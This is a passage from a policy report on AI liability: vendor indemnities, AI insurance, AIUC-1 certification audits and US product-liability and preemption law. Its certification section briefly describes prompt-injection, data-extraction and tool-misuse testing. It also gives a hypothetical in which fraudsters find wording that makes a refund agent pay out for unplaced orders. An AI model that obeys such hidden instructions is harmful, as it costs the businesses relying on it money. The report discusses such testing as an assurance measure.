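Microsoft's version applies only if customers keep the built-in content filters on, have the rights to whatever they put in, and do not try to generate infringing material. According to Microsoft, the original commitment, which took effect on October 1, 2023, excluded free and consumer products and custom-built Copilots. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, customers who build their own products on the Azure OpenAI Service must also put in place every safeguard that the service's documentation requires. Copilots with fixed safety systems have no such additional requirements.

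These conditions make the promise work like a small private safe harbor, giving the customer legal protection in return for meeting a safety standard. But no outside body examines the customer beforehand. Whether it met the conditions matters only after somebody sues, when Microsoft has a financial reason to find that it did not. Berry (2025), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, concluded that few customers will meet the conditions and expected compliance to require extra services and staff training. A customer could reasonably want a certificate, because an independent finding that the safeguards were in place would help in a dispute with Microsoft. Microsoft could also settle the matter by checking customers' settings itself, since the service runs on its own computers.

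### What the clauses leave out

All of these commitments concern intellectual property. If a patient sues a hospital because an AI system contributed to a stroke, a copyright indemnity does not cover the claim, and the hospital has to rely on its insurance or on other terms in its contract with the supplier.

Other contract terms usually limit what the supplier owes. Redress Compliance's *Why Microsoft's AI Terms Deserve Scrutiny in 2026* says that Microsoft's standard enterprise terms cap its liability at the fees paid for the service over the previous 12 months. A customer with 5,000 Copilot users at $30 each a month pays $1.8 million a year, so if a Copilot error cost it $10 million, it would bear at least $8.2 million itself. It might bear the whole loss, because the terms also exclude lost profits in most cases and losses from output that the customer chose to act on. Redress Compliance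 sells contract reviews and benefits from alarming customers, but a cap of a year's fees is common in business software.

Vendors thus promise the most protection against copyright claims and much less against injuries and costly mistakes, the harms that safety testing aims to prevent. Customers may have pushed hardest on copyright because lawsuits over it were already under way in 2023. Vendors may also find copyright protection easier to promise because they control the training data and the filters, but not what a hospital does with a recommendation.

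The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow some military uses of its models. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections. Anthropic expects these customers to raise their concerns with its sales staff rather than with legislators.

### Why a small vendor cannot match the promise

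An indemnity is worth only as much as the vendor can pay. Suppose a startup with $1 million in assets has 200 customers and gives each of them an uncapped copyright indemnity. If a photographer wins $50,000 from one customer, the startup can pay in full. But if the photographer objects to something in the training data, every customer may face the same claim. If all 200 lose $50,000 each, the startup owes $10 million and can pay each customer only about $5,000. The same $10 million would be less than 0.01% of Anthropic's cash.

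A careful buyer will see this and may choose the large vendor even if the startup's product is better. The startup could buy insurance to back its promise, but insurers dislike this kind of loss because one cause produces all the claims. It could also build on a large developer's model and, if it paid for the service and followed the terms, claim on that developer's indemnity when somebody sued it. The startup's customers have no contract with the developer, so they would still depend on the startup's promise and its ability to recover the money from the developer.

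Copyright indemnities from a few large suppliers give small companies a reason to build on those suppliers' models instead of training their own or using free ones. This concentrates the market even without any law or certification requirement. It also makes correlated losses more likely, because more products share the same faults.

### Have investors asked for legal protection or certification?

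There is little direct evidence that investors or lenders have asked for advance indemnity or certification. In public, they and the analysts who advise them have mostly asked for information. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst told investors to look in the prospectus for disclosure about serious safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. In June, PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 and said that the filing could move it anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. PitchBook also wanted a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029, and said that without one the share price would continue to include a risk premium. Investors who worry about a risk can pay less for the shares without any new legislation.

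The public demands so far look like this:

| What somebody wants | Who wants it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure about incidents, governance and testing | Analysts advising investors | Morningstar and PitchBook on Anthropic's share sale |
| Money set aside for claims | The developers themselves | Dey on OpenAI's talks about a captive |
| Contract terms | Customers | Microsoft on its copyright commitment |
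| Certification standards | An insurance executive | Evan Greenberg of Chubb, who expects them to help insurers decide whom to cover |

OpenAI has also taken a public position on an Illinois bill that would shield developers from some liability, but a developer's stance is only indirect evidence of what its investors want.

Some investors may see certification as a drawback. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. Morningstar's analyst advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases. A certificate that every competitor also needed would be easier for investors to accept, because no company would fall behind by waiting for it.

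Shareholders who wanted certification could not easily force it on Anthropic, because the founders' company will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust will choose a majority of the directors. Investors in other companies may have more influence.

The lack of public requests is weak evidence that investors do not want legal protection. Prospectuses and analysts' notes are meant to help people value shares, so a venture fund that wanted a safe harbor would more likely approach legislators directly or through a trade association. The conditions it sets for a startup stay in private contracts. Testimony and lobbying records would be a better test of whether investors want protection.

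CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that many US companies cannot, in practice, do anything they cannot insure. This is more plausible for small businesses than for big developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which are clear exceptions. A small contractor's clients often ask for proof of liability insurance before letting it start work, and lenders commonly require borrowers to stay insured. If a generative AI exclusion leaves a gap in that cover, the contractor could lose a job or a loan. It would probably first look for another insurer or stop using the AI tool, both of which are much quicker than changing the law.

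## Audits as a condition of insurance

An insurer can create a certification system without any new law by listing the safety measures it wants, sending someone to check for them, and selling cover only to companies that pass. A few AI insurers have started to do this. If customers also refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers, those suppliers need the certificate to stay in business, but there is much less evidence that customers will do so.

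Insurers want audits because they know little about what they are covering. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in its market and concluded that most answers reflected opinion rather than data. According to CSIS, insurers were collecting little information on how their customers used AI.

### One policy from start to finish

AIUC, whose report on AI agents contained the $100 billion scenario, has the most complete system. It publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and arranges insurance for agents that meet it. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic (Fortune, 2025), and had raised $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

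A hypothetical startup with $1 million in assets sells retailers an AI agent that answers shoppers' questions and issues refunds. The steps below follow AIUC's published standard and the accounts of companies that work with it.

The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 active requirements, some of them optional, in six groups: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. For the startup, the obvious danger is an unauthorised refund. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), uses this case as an example. The agent may use only approved payment tools, within set limits. To show this, the startup submits its tool restriction settings, its transaction limits, and records of how the agent used the tools. It can also have a person approve sensitive payments, but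 this is optional.

An outside auditor accredited by AIUC then checks the controls and paperwork, while AIUC tests the agent. AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the auditor's material. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes the same division of work. Sensiba, an accounting firm that sells these audits, says the auditor also reviews production code, configuration and logs.

Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports more than 5,000 test scenarios. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has an interest in the subject. Many of the scenarios involve prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Others try to extract data or misuse the agent's tools. Human testers also try multi-step attacks. Fin, which sells customer-service agents, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that the whole process takes roughly four to ten weeks.

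Suppose the startup's agent passes all 5,000 scenarios. If each were an independent attempt, the insurer could be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate was below about 0.06%. At that rate, an agent that faced a million attacks in a year could still fail 600 times. The real uncertainty is larger because, as Mindgard notes, many scenarios are variants of the same technique, and because attackers look for techniques that the test leaves out. But the insurer still learns more from a few weeks of testing than from a year in which a few hundred customers made no claims.

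The certificate lasts 12 months and covers one particular agent. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify and with which tools and data. If the startup later sold a version that could also change customers' bank details, the old certificate would provide little information about that version.

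Once it has the certificate, the startup can apply for insurance. AIUC insures each customer for up to $50 million, according to CSIS. Both the price and the availability of cover depend on the audit results, and safer systems get better terms, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025). The size of the discount does not appear to be public. AIUC has no list price for certification, and Mindgard says the cost depends on the size of the deployment, the choice of auditor and the number of faults to fix.

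AIUC is reportedly not a licensed insurer. It designs the policy and sets the premium, while a licensed partner issues the policy and pays the claims. Mindgard names Beazley as one such partner. AIUC earns a commission, which may rise if claims are low, so it has a stake in certifying safe agents, though a smaller one than the insurer that pays the claims has.

The standard requires outside tests at least every three months during the policy year. The tests check for harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, invented information and unauthorised use of tools. The startup also has to keep logs of what the agent does. Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, although failure puts the certificate at risk. A startup whose contracts require the certificate would want to know how long it had to fix the problem.

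Suppose fraudsters discover wording that gets the agent to refund orders nobody placed, and one retailer loses $2 million before it notices. The startup could pay at most half of that without insurance. If it were insured, the insurer would first want to know whether the agent that failed was the one that passed the tests, and then what it did. AIUC recommends using records of inputs, tool use and human approvals to establish this, because a model's explanation may not match the steps it took.

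The startup's contract could leave the retailer with much less than $2 million. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes, so if the contract limits the startup's liability to a year's fees of, say, $60,000, its policy would need to pay no more than that. The retailer would then need cover of its own. Insurance Journal reports that AIUC offers cover to vendors' customers as well as vendors. These policies are too new for disputed claims to have shown how insurers will interpret them.

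### Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo

Other insurers also examine AI before or during cover, but their policies pay for different things. CSIS describes what each policy covers, and Parekh's newsletter, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, gives the limits for Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo.

| Seller | What the policy pays for | Highest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC | Losses when a certified agent fails | $50 million |
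| Munich Re | A model that performs below an agreed level | $50 million |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | About $9 million |

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold its aiSure cover since 2018. Munich Re and the customer agree on a measure, such as accuracy, and a minimum level for one use of a model, and Munich Re pays if the model falls below that level. For example, a lender might buy software that catches 95% of ineligible mortgage applications in testing, with the policy's threshold set at 92%. If the software catches only 88% during the year, the lender can claim for the shortfall without having been sued and without proving that the developer was careless.

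This arrangement avoids many of the arguments about whether AI caused a loss, but it needs a reliable way of knowing the right answer. A lender eventually learns which applications it should have refused, whereas there is no comparable score for a chatbot that gives health advice to thousands of people. Munich Re also does its own assessment, while AIUC uses a public standard. According to CSIS, Munich Re evaluated the mortgage-screening tool that it insures. The customer gets cover from such a check, but no certificate that other insurers or buyers would recognise.

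Armilla is a managing general agent, which prices and sells policies while other insurers carry the risk, in this case two groups at Lloyd's run by Chaucer and Axis Capital. Its policies cover regulatory violations as well as poor performance. Testudo's policy covers lawsuits, so it suits a company that fears being sued but has no single model it could sensibly have tested.

Insurance that depends on testing suits AI vendors better than ordinary users. AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy in October 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, not for customers of services such as ChatGPT. CSIS explains that an insurer can check the training data and controls of a company that runs its own model, whereas a company that only uses someone else's model, like the contractor who wrote one estimate with a chatbot, has little to show.

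The limits are also far too low for the largest developers. George Lewin-Smith of Testudo told the Wall Street Journal that such companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth" (quoted in Parekh 2026, *AI*). More testing would help only partly, because the capital charge comes mostly from correlated losses. A hundred certified agents built on one model could still all fail at once. AIUC itself warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can become "a source of correlated false confidence".

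AIUC-1 also does not focus on the catastrophes that Anthropic's prospectus describes. One of its 51 requirements deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and a vendor can meet it by either implementing safeguards or documenting them. That is reasonable for an AI agent that handles refunds, but such a certificate is poor evidence about the underlying model's most dangerous abilities.

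### Why a vendor would agree to an audit

The invented firms from the start of the report help show what an audit changes. Each could cause a $10 million loss. Without testing, the chance of harm is 5%. Thorough testing costs $150,000 and cuts that chance to 0.5%. Suppose an insurer sells full cover and, ignoring its expenses and capital, sets the premium equal to expected claims.

If the insurer cannot see how much a firm tests, it has to assume no testing and charge $500,000. If an audit shows that the firm tests thoroughly, the premium is $50,000, and the firm's total cost, including testing, is $200,000. An audit is therefore worth up to $300,000 to a firm that tests thoroughly and wants insurance.

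But a firm with few assets may prefer no insurance:

| Firm's assets | Cheapest choice without insurance | Cost with insurance and thorough testing | Extra cost of being insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $50,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| $3 million | $110,000 | $200,000 | $90,000 |
| $10 million | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

The $1 million firm will buy the policy only if being insured brings in at least $150,000 of extra profit, for instance from customers who would otherwise go elsewhere. Legislators could make insurance compulsory. Without such a law, the pressure to buy has to come from customers, and the firms that most need to test more have the least reason of their own to buy.

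Demand for AI cover seems real. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six large markets. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI threats, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it, according to CSIS. But respondents weren't committing to buy anything, and the question was about their own companies' insurance. A company can want cover for itself without insisting that its suppliers get certified.

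### ISO/IEC 42001 and the wider assurance market

Insurers can also draw on checks that companies already buy for other reasons. The best-known for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible, how it identifies risks, and whether it reviews and corrects its own work.

Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. In the first stage, auditors spend a day or two reading documents and meeting the people in charge. In the second, usually four to twelve weeks later, they examine whether the system works in practice. If more than six months pass between the stages, the company may have to repeat the first.

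The startup could pass both stages with an agent that a clever customer could easily trick, because neither stage requires anyone to attack the agent. An ISO certificate gives an insurer some reason to think that the company will notice and fix problems, but it does not measure how often the agent fails, which the insurer needs to know to set the premium. Zeltser advises buyers to look for both certificates, since one covers the agent and the other the organisation around it.

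The two systems also differ in who approves the auditors. National accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, while AIUC accredits its own auditors. BSI, the British standards and certification company, works under both systems. It holds approvals from American, Dutch and British accreditation bodies, and it also audits operational controls for AIUC-1.

A third kind of check, the SOC 2 report, may do more to spread AIUC-1 than AIUC's own insurance does. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security. American business customers routinely ask software suppliers for one. Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026) reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in October 2026 to offer a combined review of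 the business risks of AI systems and agents. The partners call it the first comprehensive independent review of its kind. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) presents it to accountants as an aid in choosing their own AI tools. If buyers add AIUC-1 to a form they already send every supplier, certification could spread even among companies that never buy AI insurance.

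In November 2024 the UK government estimated that 524 companies in the UK sold AI assurance (testing, auditing and certifying AI systems), employed about 12,600 people in that work and added about £1 billion to the economy. It thought the market could exceed £6.5 billion by 2035. Only 84 of the companies specialised in AI assurance, and the rest sold it alongside other services. The estimate covers much more than certification and does not count the audits that insurers asked for.

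### Boilers and electrical goods

Insurers have made inspection a condition of coverage before, sometimes decades before a legislature acted. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company started in Connecticut in 1866, when boiler explosions regularly killed factory workers and steamboat passengers. Its inspectors examined a boiler before the company insured it and periodically afterwards. The company spent much of the premium on inspections. Massachusetts adopted detailed rules for building boilers only in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. Many states now let insurers' inspectors carry out legally required boiler inspections.

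William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected wiring for insurers at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, used insurers' money to open a laboratory there the next year to test electrical goods. It became Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark still appears on American appliances. Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Its model codes have no legal force until a state or local government adopts them. Most do, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set prices accordingly, as CSIS explains.

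These precedents support the idea that private conditions can grow into public rules, but they give less support to the idea that certification needs protection from liability. Boiler owners accepted inspection to get insurance and avoid explosions, and a certificate did not stop an injured worker from suing.

AI agents are harder to inspect than boilers. An inspector could check a boiler for corrosion, test it under pressure, and expect to find it much the same on the next visit, but a developer can update the model behind an agent overnight. Boilers also mostly failed one at a time, so Hartford could spread the risk over many factories. Because Hartford employed the inspectors and paid claims from its own funds, a careless inspection could cost it money.

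### The record of cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a more recent precedent, and a discouraging one. Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University argued in a 2025 study that it largely failed to make companies more secure. According to CSIS's summary of their evidence, insurers competed by offering lower prices and broader cover, and did little to demand better security. They set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed customers who paid ransoms, which arguably helped to finance the criminals they were insuring against.

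Competition weakens an insurer's standards. If one insurer demands an expensive security test and another accepts a short questionnaire, many customers will choose the second. The strict insurer loses business at once, but the lenient one discovers its mistake only when claims arrive, which can take years with a new kind of risk.

Insurers also learned less from breaches than one might expect. In an earlier study with Daniel Woods, based on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers and forensic firms, Schwarcz and Wolff found that lawyers often ran the investigation after a breach so that its findings would stay confidential in a lawsuit. The lawyers also discouraged forensic firms from writing full reports. An AI company facing a lawsuit would have the same reason to keep its investigation private, even if its insurer had required good logs.

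CSIS accepts this criticism but thinks AI insurers could do better. In its view, cyber insurance failed because insurers could not see inside their customers' systems, never pooled data on incidents and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. AI insurers could avoid this if they had that access, data and set of standards from the start. Schwarcz and Wolff mainly recommend that regulators require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form, instead of waiting for insurers to gather the data.

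Elsewhere in the same paper, CSIS says, somewhat inconsistently, that insurers' requirements largely determined how companies practiced cybersecurity. Both statements could be partly true, since a questionnaire can make thousands of companies adopt the same measures without showing whether the measures work. But if so, it is unclear from the cyber record how much the requirements helped, and the case for AI insurance should not rest on that record.

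AIUC's design answers some of the criticism because the product itself is tested every three months against a published standard. Testing one agent is more practical than testing a whole company network with thousands of laptops and users. Beazley, which reportedly provides some of the capacity behind AIUC, asks its own customers structured questions about AI governance, which looks more like the cyber approach.

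The design does not address competition, though, and for now AIUC's main competitor is ordinary insurance. According to Parekh, the broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks now insured are covered silently, meaning under policies that do not mention AI. A company with such a policy may already have cover without an audit. It has little reason to buy a second policy with strict conditions unless its current insurer starts using the exclusions it has filed or a large customer asks for proof. The reply to Schwarcz and Wolff is strongest as an account of what AI insurers could do, because there is not much evidence so far that their requirements have reduced harm.

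### What the certificate gives its holder

A company with an AIUC-1 certificate can apply for cover that its general liability policy may exclude, and it can show the certificate to cautious buyers. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* compares AIUC-1 with the standards that let businesses adopt card payments and cloud services without vetting each supplier from scratch. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, bought the first policy based on the standard, for its voice agents. Its co-founder Mati Staniszewski said that the certificate gives the company's partners a security framework and insurance cover, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Because ElevenLabs holds the certificate, evidence that buyers had chosen the company because of it would be more persuasive than his statement.

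Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and UiPath contributed technical advice to the standard, according to Mindgard. This shows interest among large companies, but not that they hold the certificate or require it of suppliers.

The certificate alone gives no protection in court, because AIUC is a private company and cannot change what its customers owe to the people they harm. AIUC wrote in its submission to the Financial Stability Board that neither assurance nor certification should imply a guarantee of safety or move accountability away from the institution using the system. AIUC was addressing banks and other financial firms, but the legal position is the same for the startup with the refund agent. Mindgard notes that the certificate does not show compliance with the EU's AI Act either, although much of the preparation overlaps. European product liability law also applies whether or not a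 product is certified, according to agentinsured-eu.pages.dev, a site that promotes its own certification method as a complement to AIUC-1.

An audit could even help the retailer in a lawsuit against the startup. The report on the refund agent would list the faults the testers found and the risks that remained after repairs. If the startup had left a fault unrepaired and the fraudsters exploited it, the retailer's lawyers would want to use the report as evidence that the startup knew about it.

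Victims can recover more when a startup is audited and insured than when the law shields it from liability. A person who loses $2 million because of the startup's agent gets nothing if the startup is immune, and at most half if its liability is capped at $1 million. If the startup is liable and its policy covers the loss with a sufficient limit, the victim can recover the full amount, even though the startup could never have paid it. The startup's investors gain too, because a covered loss no longer uses up the company's assets, though they would still bear anything above the limit or outside the policy's terms.

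## Meeting a standard as a defence in court

A private certificate does not make a company immune from liability, but a judge or jury may consider the standard behind it. In most American cases, a company can use its compliance with a standard as evidence and still lose. In a few situations, the injured person cannot sue over the product's design at all.

In a hypothetical case that illustrates the differences, a company adds AI to a navigation device for sinus surgery, similar to the one in the Texas suits. During an operation, the software shows the surgeon's instrument several millimetres from its true position, the instrument damages an artery, and the patient has a stroke. Her losses total $10 million. The company had met every safety standard that applied to the device.

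### Compliance as evidence

The patient can sue in negligence, arguing that the maker was careless, and also in product liability, arguing that the device was defective. If she claims the design was defective, she usually has to show that a safer design was feasible.

American judges settled long ago that following common practice does not prove care. The leading case is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugs that lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in March 1928. Two radio forecasts that day pointed to worsening weather, and four other tows sheltered behind a breakwater after receiving the first. The masters of the two tugs heard neither, because the only receivers on board were their own sets, which did not work. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with receivers, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs liable. He reasoned that receivers were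 cheap and fairly reliable, and that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

If one or two of the device maker's rivals had added a cheap check that warns the surgeon when two position readings disagree, the patient could make the same argument. The maker could not win just by saying that most of the industry had no such check.

Meeting a government rule counts for more than following custom, but it is not usually decisive either. Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998, treats a product that breaks a safety statute or regulation as defective with respect to the risks the rule was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court properly considers that fact but may still find a defect, usually because safety rules set a minimum and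 a careful maker sometimes has to do more.

So the maker of the navigation device can tell the jury that it met the standards, and that may persuade the jury. Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, relied on this in 2025 when it opposed a bill to protect certified AI developers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the group argued that if a certifier set meaningful standards, a company could already claim that meeting them fulfilled its duty of care. If the standards were poor, the group saw no reason for the victim to lose the case.

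That is a fair description of the law, but it offers investors little certainty. Suppose the patient has a 50% chance of winning her $10 million if the maker can't show that it met any standards, and a 30% chance if it can. Showing this cuts the maker's expected payment from $5 million to $3 million, but it could still have to pay $10 million. An insurer that fears one ruinous judgment therefore has to hold nearly as much capital as it would if the maker had met no standards.

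In Pennsylvania, the jury might not hear that a product met a standard. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (2023) excluded evidence of compliance with industry and government standards from strict product liability cases, which depend on the condition of the product and not on how careful its maker was. The justices issued an opinion announcing the judgment, which means no majority agreed on all the reasoning, so the court may revisit the question.

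### State laws that presume a compliant product is safe

Some state legislatures have given compliance much more legal weight. A 2003 Texas statute creates a rebuttable presumption that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design if the design met mandatory federal safety standards. Those standards must have applied when the manufacturer made the product and governed the risk that caused the harm.

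The Supreme Court of Texas showed the value of this presumption in June 2024, when it decided *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*. In 2015, Milburn took an Uber in Dallas and sat in the middle of the back row of a Honda Odyssey. The seat belt there hung from the ceiling and had a detachable anchor, which was not fastened, so when she buckled the belt across her body, her lap stayed unbelted. A truck hit the van, which rolled over, and the crash left her quadriplegic.

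At trial her side presented two studies in which 50 of 53 people fastened the unanchored belt wrongly. The jury accepted that Honda had met the federal standard but found the standard inadequate. It set her damages at about $37 million and assigned Honda 63% of the responsibility, and the judge ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million.

The Texas court threw out the award by seven votes to two. Its reasoning went in steps:

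1. The federal seat belt standard expressly allowed a detachable belt in that kind of seat. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had considered the danger of misuse when it allowed the design in 2004, and had required a key-like tool to release the anchor. The standard therefore governed the risk that injured Milburn.
2. Honda met the standard, so the presumption applied.
3. To overcome it, Milburn had to prove that the standard itself was inadequate to protect the public. Proving that the belt was defective was not enough, because she would have had to prove that anyway and the presumption would then do nothing.
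4. Her experts had criticised the belt but not NHTSA's decision. One of them had never read the standard.

Justice Devine, dissenting at the Supreme Court of Texas, slightly overstated the ruling when he objected that the majority had turned a rebuttable presumption into a conclusive one. The majority said a victim could still win by showing that the agency had ignored a risk, or that new technology or injury data had made the standard out of date by the time of manufacture. But it also expected most victims to need a witness who knows how the agency makes its rules, and such witnesses are harder to find than engineers who can test a seat belt.

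The opening for new technology could matter more for AI than for seat belts. Carmakers had already used the seat belt design for years, with no reported injuries from it, when NHTSA approved it. A standard for AI software could be out of date within months. A court would also have to decide when a product that changes with each update was "manufactured".

In an earlier Texas decision, *Kia Motors v. Ruiz* (2014), the court denied Kia a presumption of no liability even though its air bags had passed the required crash tests. An air bag had failed to open in a real collision, allegedly because of faulty wiring connectors. The presumption did not apply because the tests assumed that the air bag would open and did not measure how often it failed to.

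The device maker in the example would probably be in Kia's position. If the federal rules it met covered labels and manufacturing practice, they did not govern the software's accuracy. The maker would be closer to Honda's position if the FDA had set a minimum accuracy for navigation software and the device had met it. A private standard such as AIUC-1 would not trigger the presumption, however strict it was, because the statute counts only mandatory standards that the federal government has adopted.

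The Texas rule has two other gaps, according to FindLaw's *Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code § 82.008*. First, it does not cover manufacturing flaws. A fault in a trained model that every hospital receives looks like a design problem, while a corrupted copy on one hospital's computer looks like a manufacturing flaw. Second, if the product went through federal approval or licensing, the patient can defeat the presumption by showing that the maker withheld relevant information from the agency and that this contributed to the injury.

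The Texas court listed ten other states with a similar presumption. Combined with Ohio, which it mentioned as a contrast, and Pennsylvania, the range looks like this:

| State | What meeting a government standard does for the maker |
|---|---|
| Texas, Oklahoma | The maker is presumptively not liable unless the victim proves that the standard was inadequate or that the maker misled the agency |
| Kansas | The court presumes the product is not defective unless the victim proves that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions |
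| Colorado, Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, Michigan, North Dakota, Tennessee, Utah | The court presumes the product is not defective, but the statute does not say how a victim can overcome this |
| Ohio | Compliance is one factor in deciding whether the product was defective |
| Pennsylvania | The jury does not hear about compliance in strict liability cases |

The maker may sell the same device in all these states, but its legal position depends on where the operation takes place. In Kansas, the patient could cite the cheap warning check as the extra precaution, so the argument from the tugboat case would still work. In Texas, if a federal accuracy standard existed, she would have to challenge the FDA's reasoning.

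Even with the strong Texas presumption, Honda won only after a three-week trial and two rounds of appeals, more than eight years after the crash. Later defendants may get a ruling sooner, because the court said that whether the presumption applies is usually a question for the judge. For an investor who wants to know the cost in advance, that procedural point may matter nearly as much as the presumption.

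### When federal approval bars the lawsuit

Most American injury suits rest on state law, which federal law can override. Lawyers call this preemption. Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield contraceptive caused serious infections and several deaths. The law bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Under Supreme Court rulings, whether a jury's verdict that a device was badly designed counts as such a requirement depends on how the FDA reviewed the device.

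The first case was the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed, probably because of a defective lead, the wire that carries the signal to the heart. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the lead under 510(k) clearance, which requires the maker to show that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA's letter to Medtronic warned that clearance was not official approval. The Court let Lohr's design claim go ahead because the FDA had compared the lead with an older product and had never formally reviewed whether its design was safe. She could also pursue claims that Medtronic had broken duties that matched the federal rules, since a state adds no new requirement by awarding damages for breaking a federal rule.

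Twelve years later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008). A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart surgery after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The label also warned against using it in patients with his condition. The catheter had received premarket approval, the FDA's full review for the riskiest devices, in which the agency examines the studies, design, manufacturing and label. The Court held that this approval set specific federal requirements for the device, so a New York jury could not in effect demand a different design. Riegel's claims over design, testing and labelling failed, as did most of his claim over manufacturing. The vote was eight to one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*.

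| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the FDA decides | The device is equivalent to an earlier one | There is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Average review in the 1980s | 20 hours | 1,200 hours |
| Devices in 2005 | 3,148 | 32 |
| AI devices, 1995 to June 2026 | 1,553 | 21 |
| Lawsuit over the design | Can go ahead | Barred |

*Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) examined all 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices. Clearances made up 96.2% of them and premarket approvals 1.3%. The other 40 used a third route, for new devices of low to moderate risk, which neither Supreme Court case considered. Nearly every AI device sold in the US therefore lacks the immunity that *Riegel* gives.

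If the FDA had cleared the navigation device as equivalent to an older one without AI, the patient could sue over the software's design and the maker would have to defend it. Premarket approval of the same device and software would defeat her design claim before a jury heard it. She could then recover from the maker only if she showed that it had broken the federal requirements, for instance by departing from the approved design.

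In these cases the protection extends only to what the reviewer examined. NHTSA had considered the misuse of detachable belts, and Honda won. Nobody had measured how often Kia's air bags failed to open, and Kia got no presumption. The FDA reviewed the catheter's own safety and effectiveness, but it only compared the pacemaker lead with devices already on the market. Giving AI certificates comparable legal force would require a review of comparable depth, which would be expensive. The FDA authorised 335 AI devices in 2025. At 1,200 hours each, full review would take about 402,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 220 people. At 20 hours each, four people could review them all in a year.

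Both figures are decades old, and clearance today is less cursory than they suggest. A study of 952 AI devices, *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, found a median of 134 days for clearance and 349 for premarket approval. These are waiting times, which don't measure review effort, but the gap is much smaller than sixty to one.

Some lawyers argue that the law should reflect changes in how the FDA clears devices. According to vLex's *Can What The Supreme Court Said About Device Clearance In Lohr*, the process in *Lohr* was temporary and required a maker only to file a notice, whereas the FDA now decides whether to allow the device to be sold. If courts accepted this argument, most AI devices could gain protection without any change in the statute. However, the Supreme Court repeated the distinction between clearance and premarket approval in *Riegel*, and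 evidence about AI devices does not help the argument. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reports that, of 717 AI radiology devices with published documents, only 33 had undergone prospective testing, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the data.

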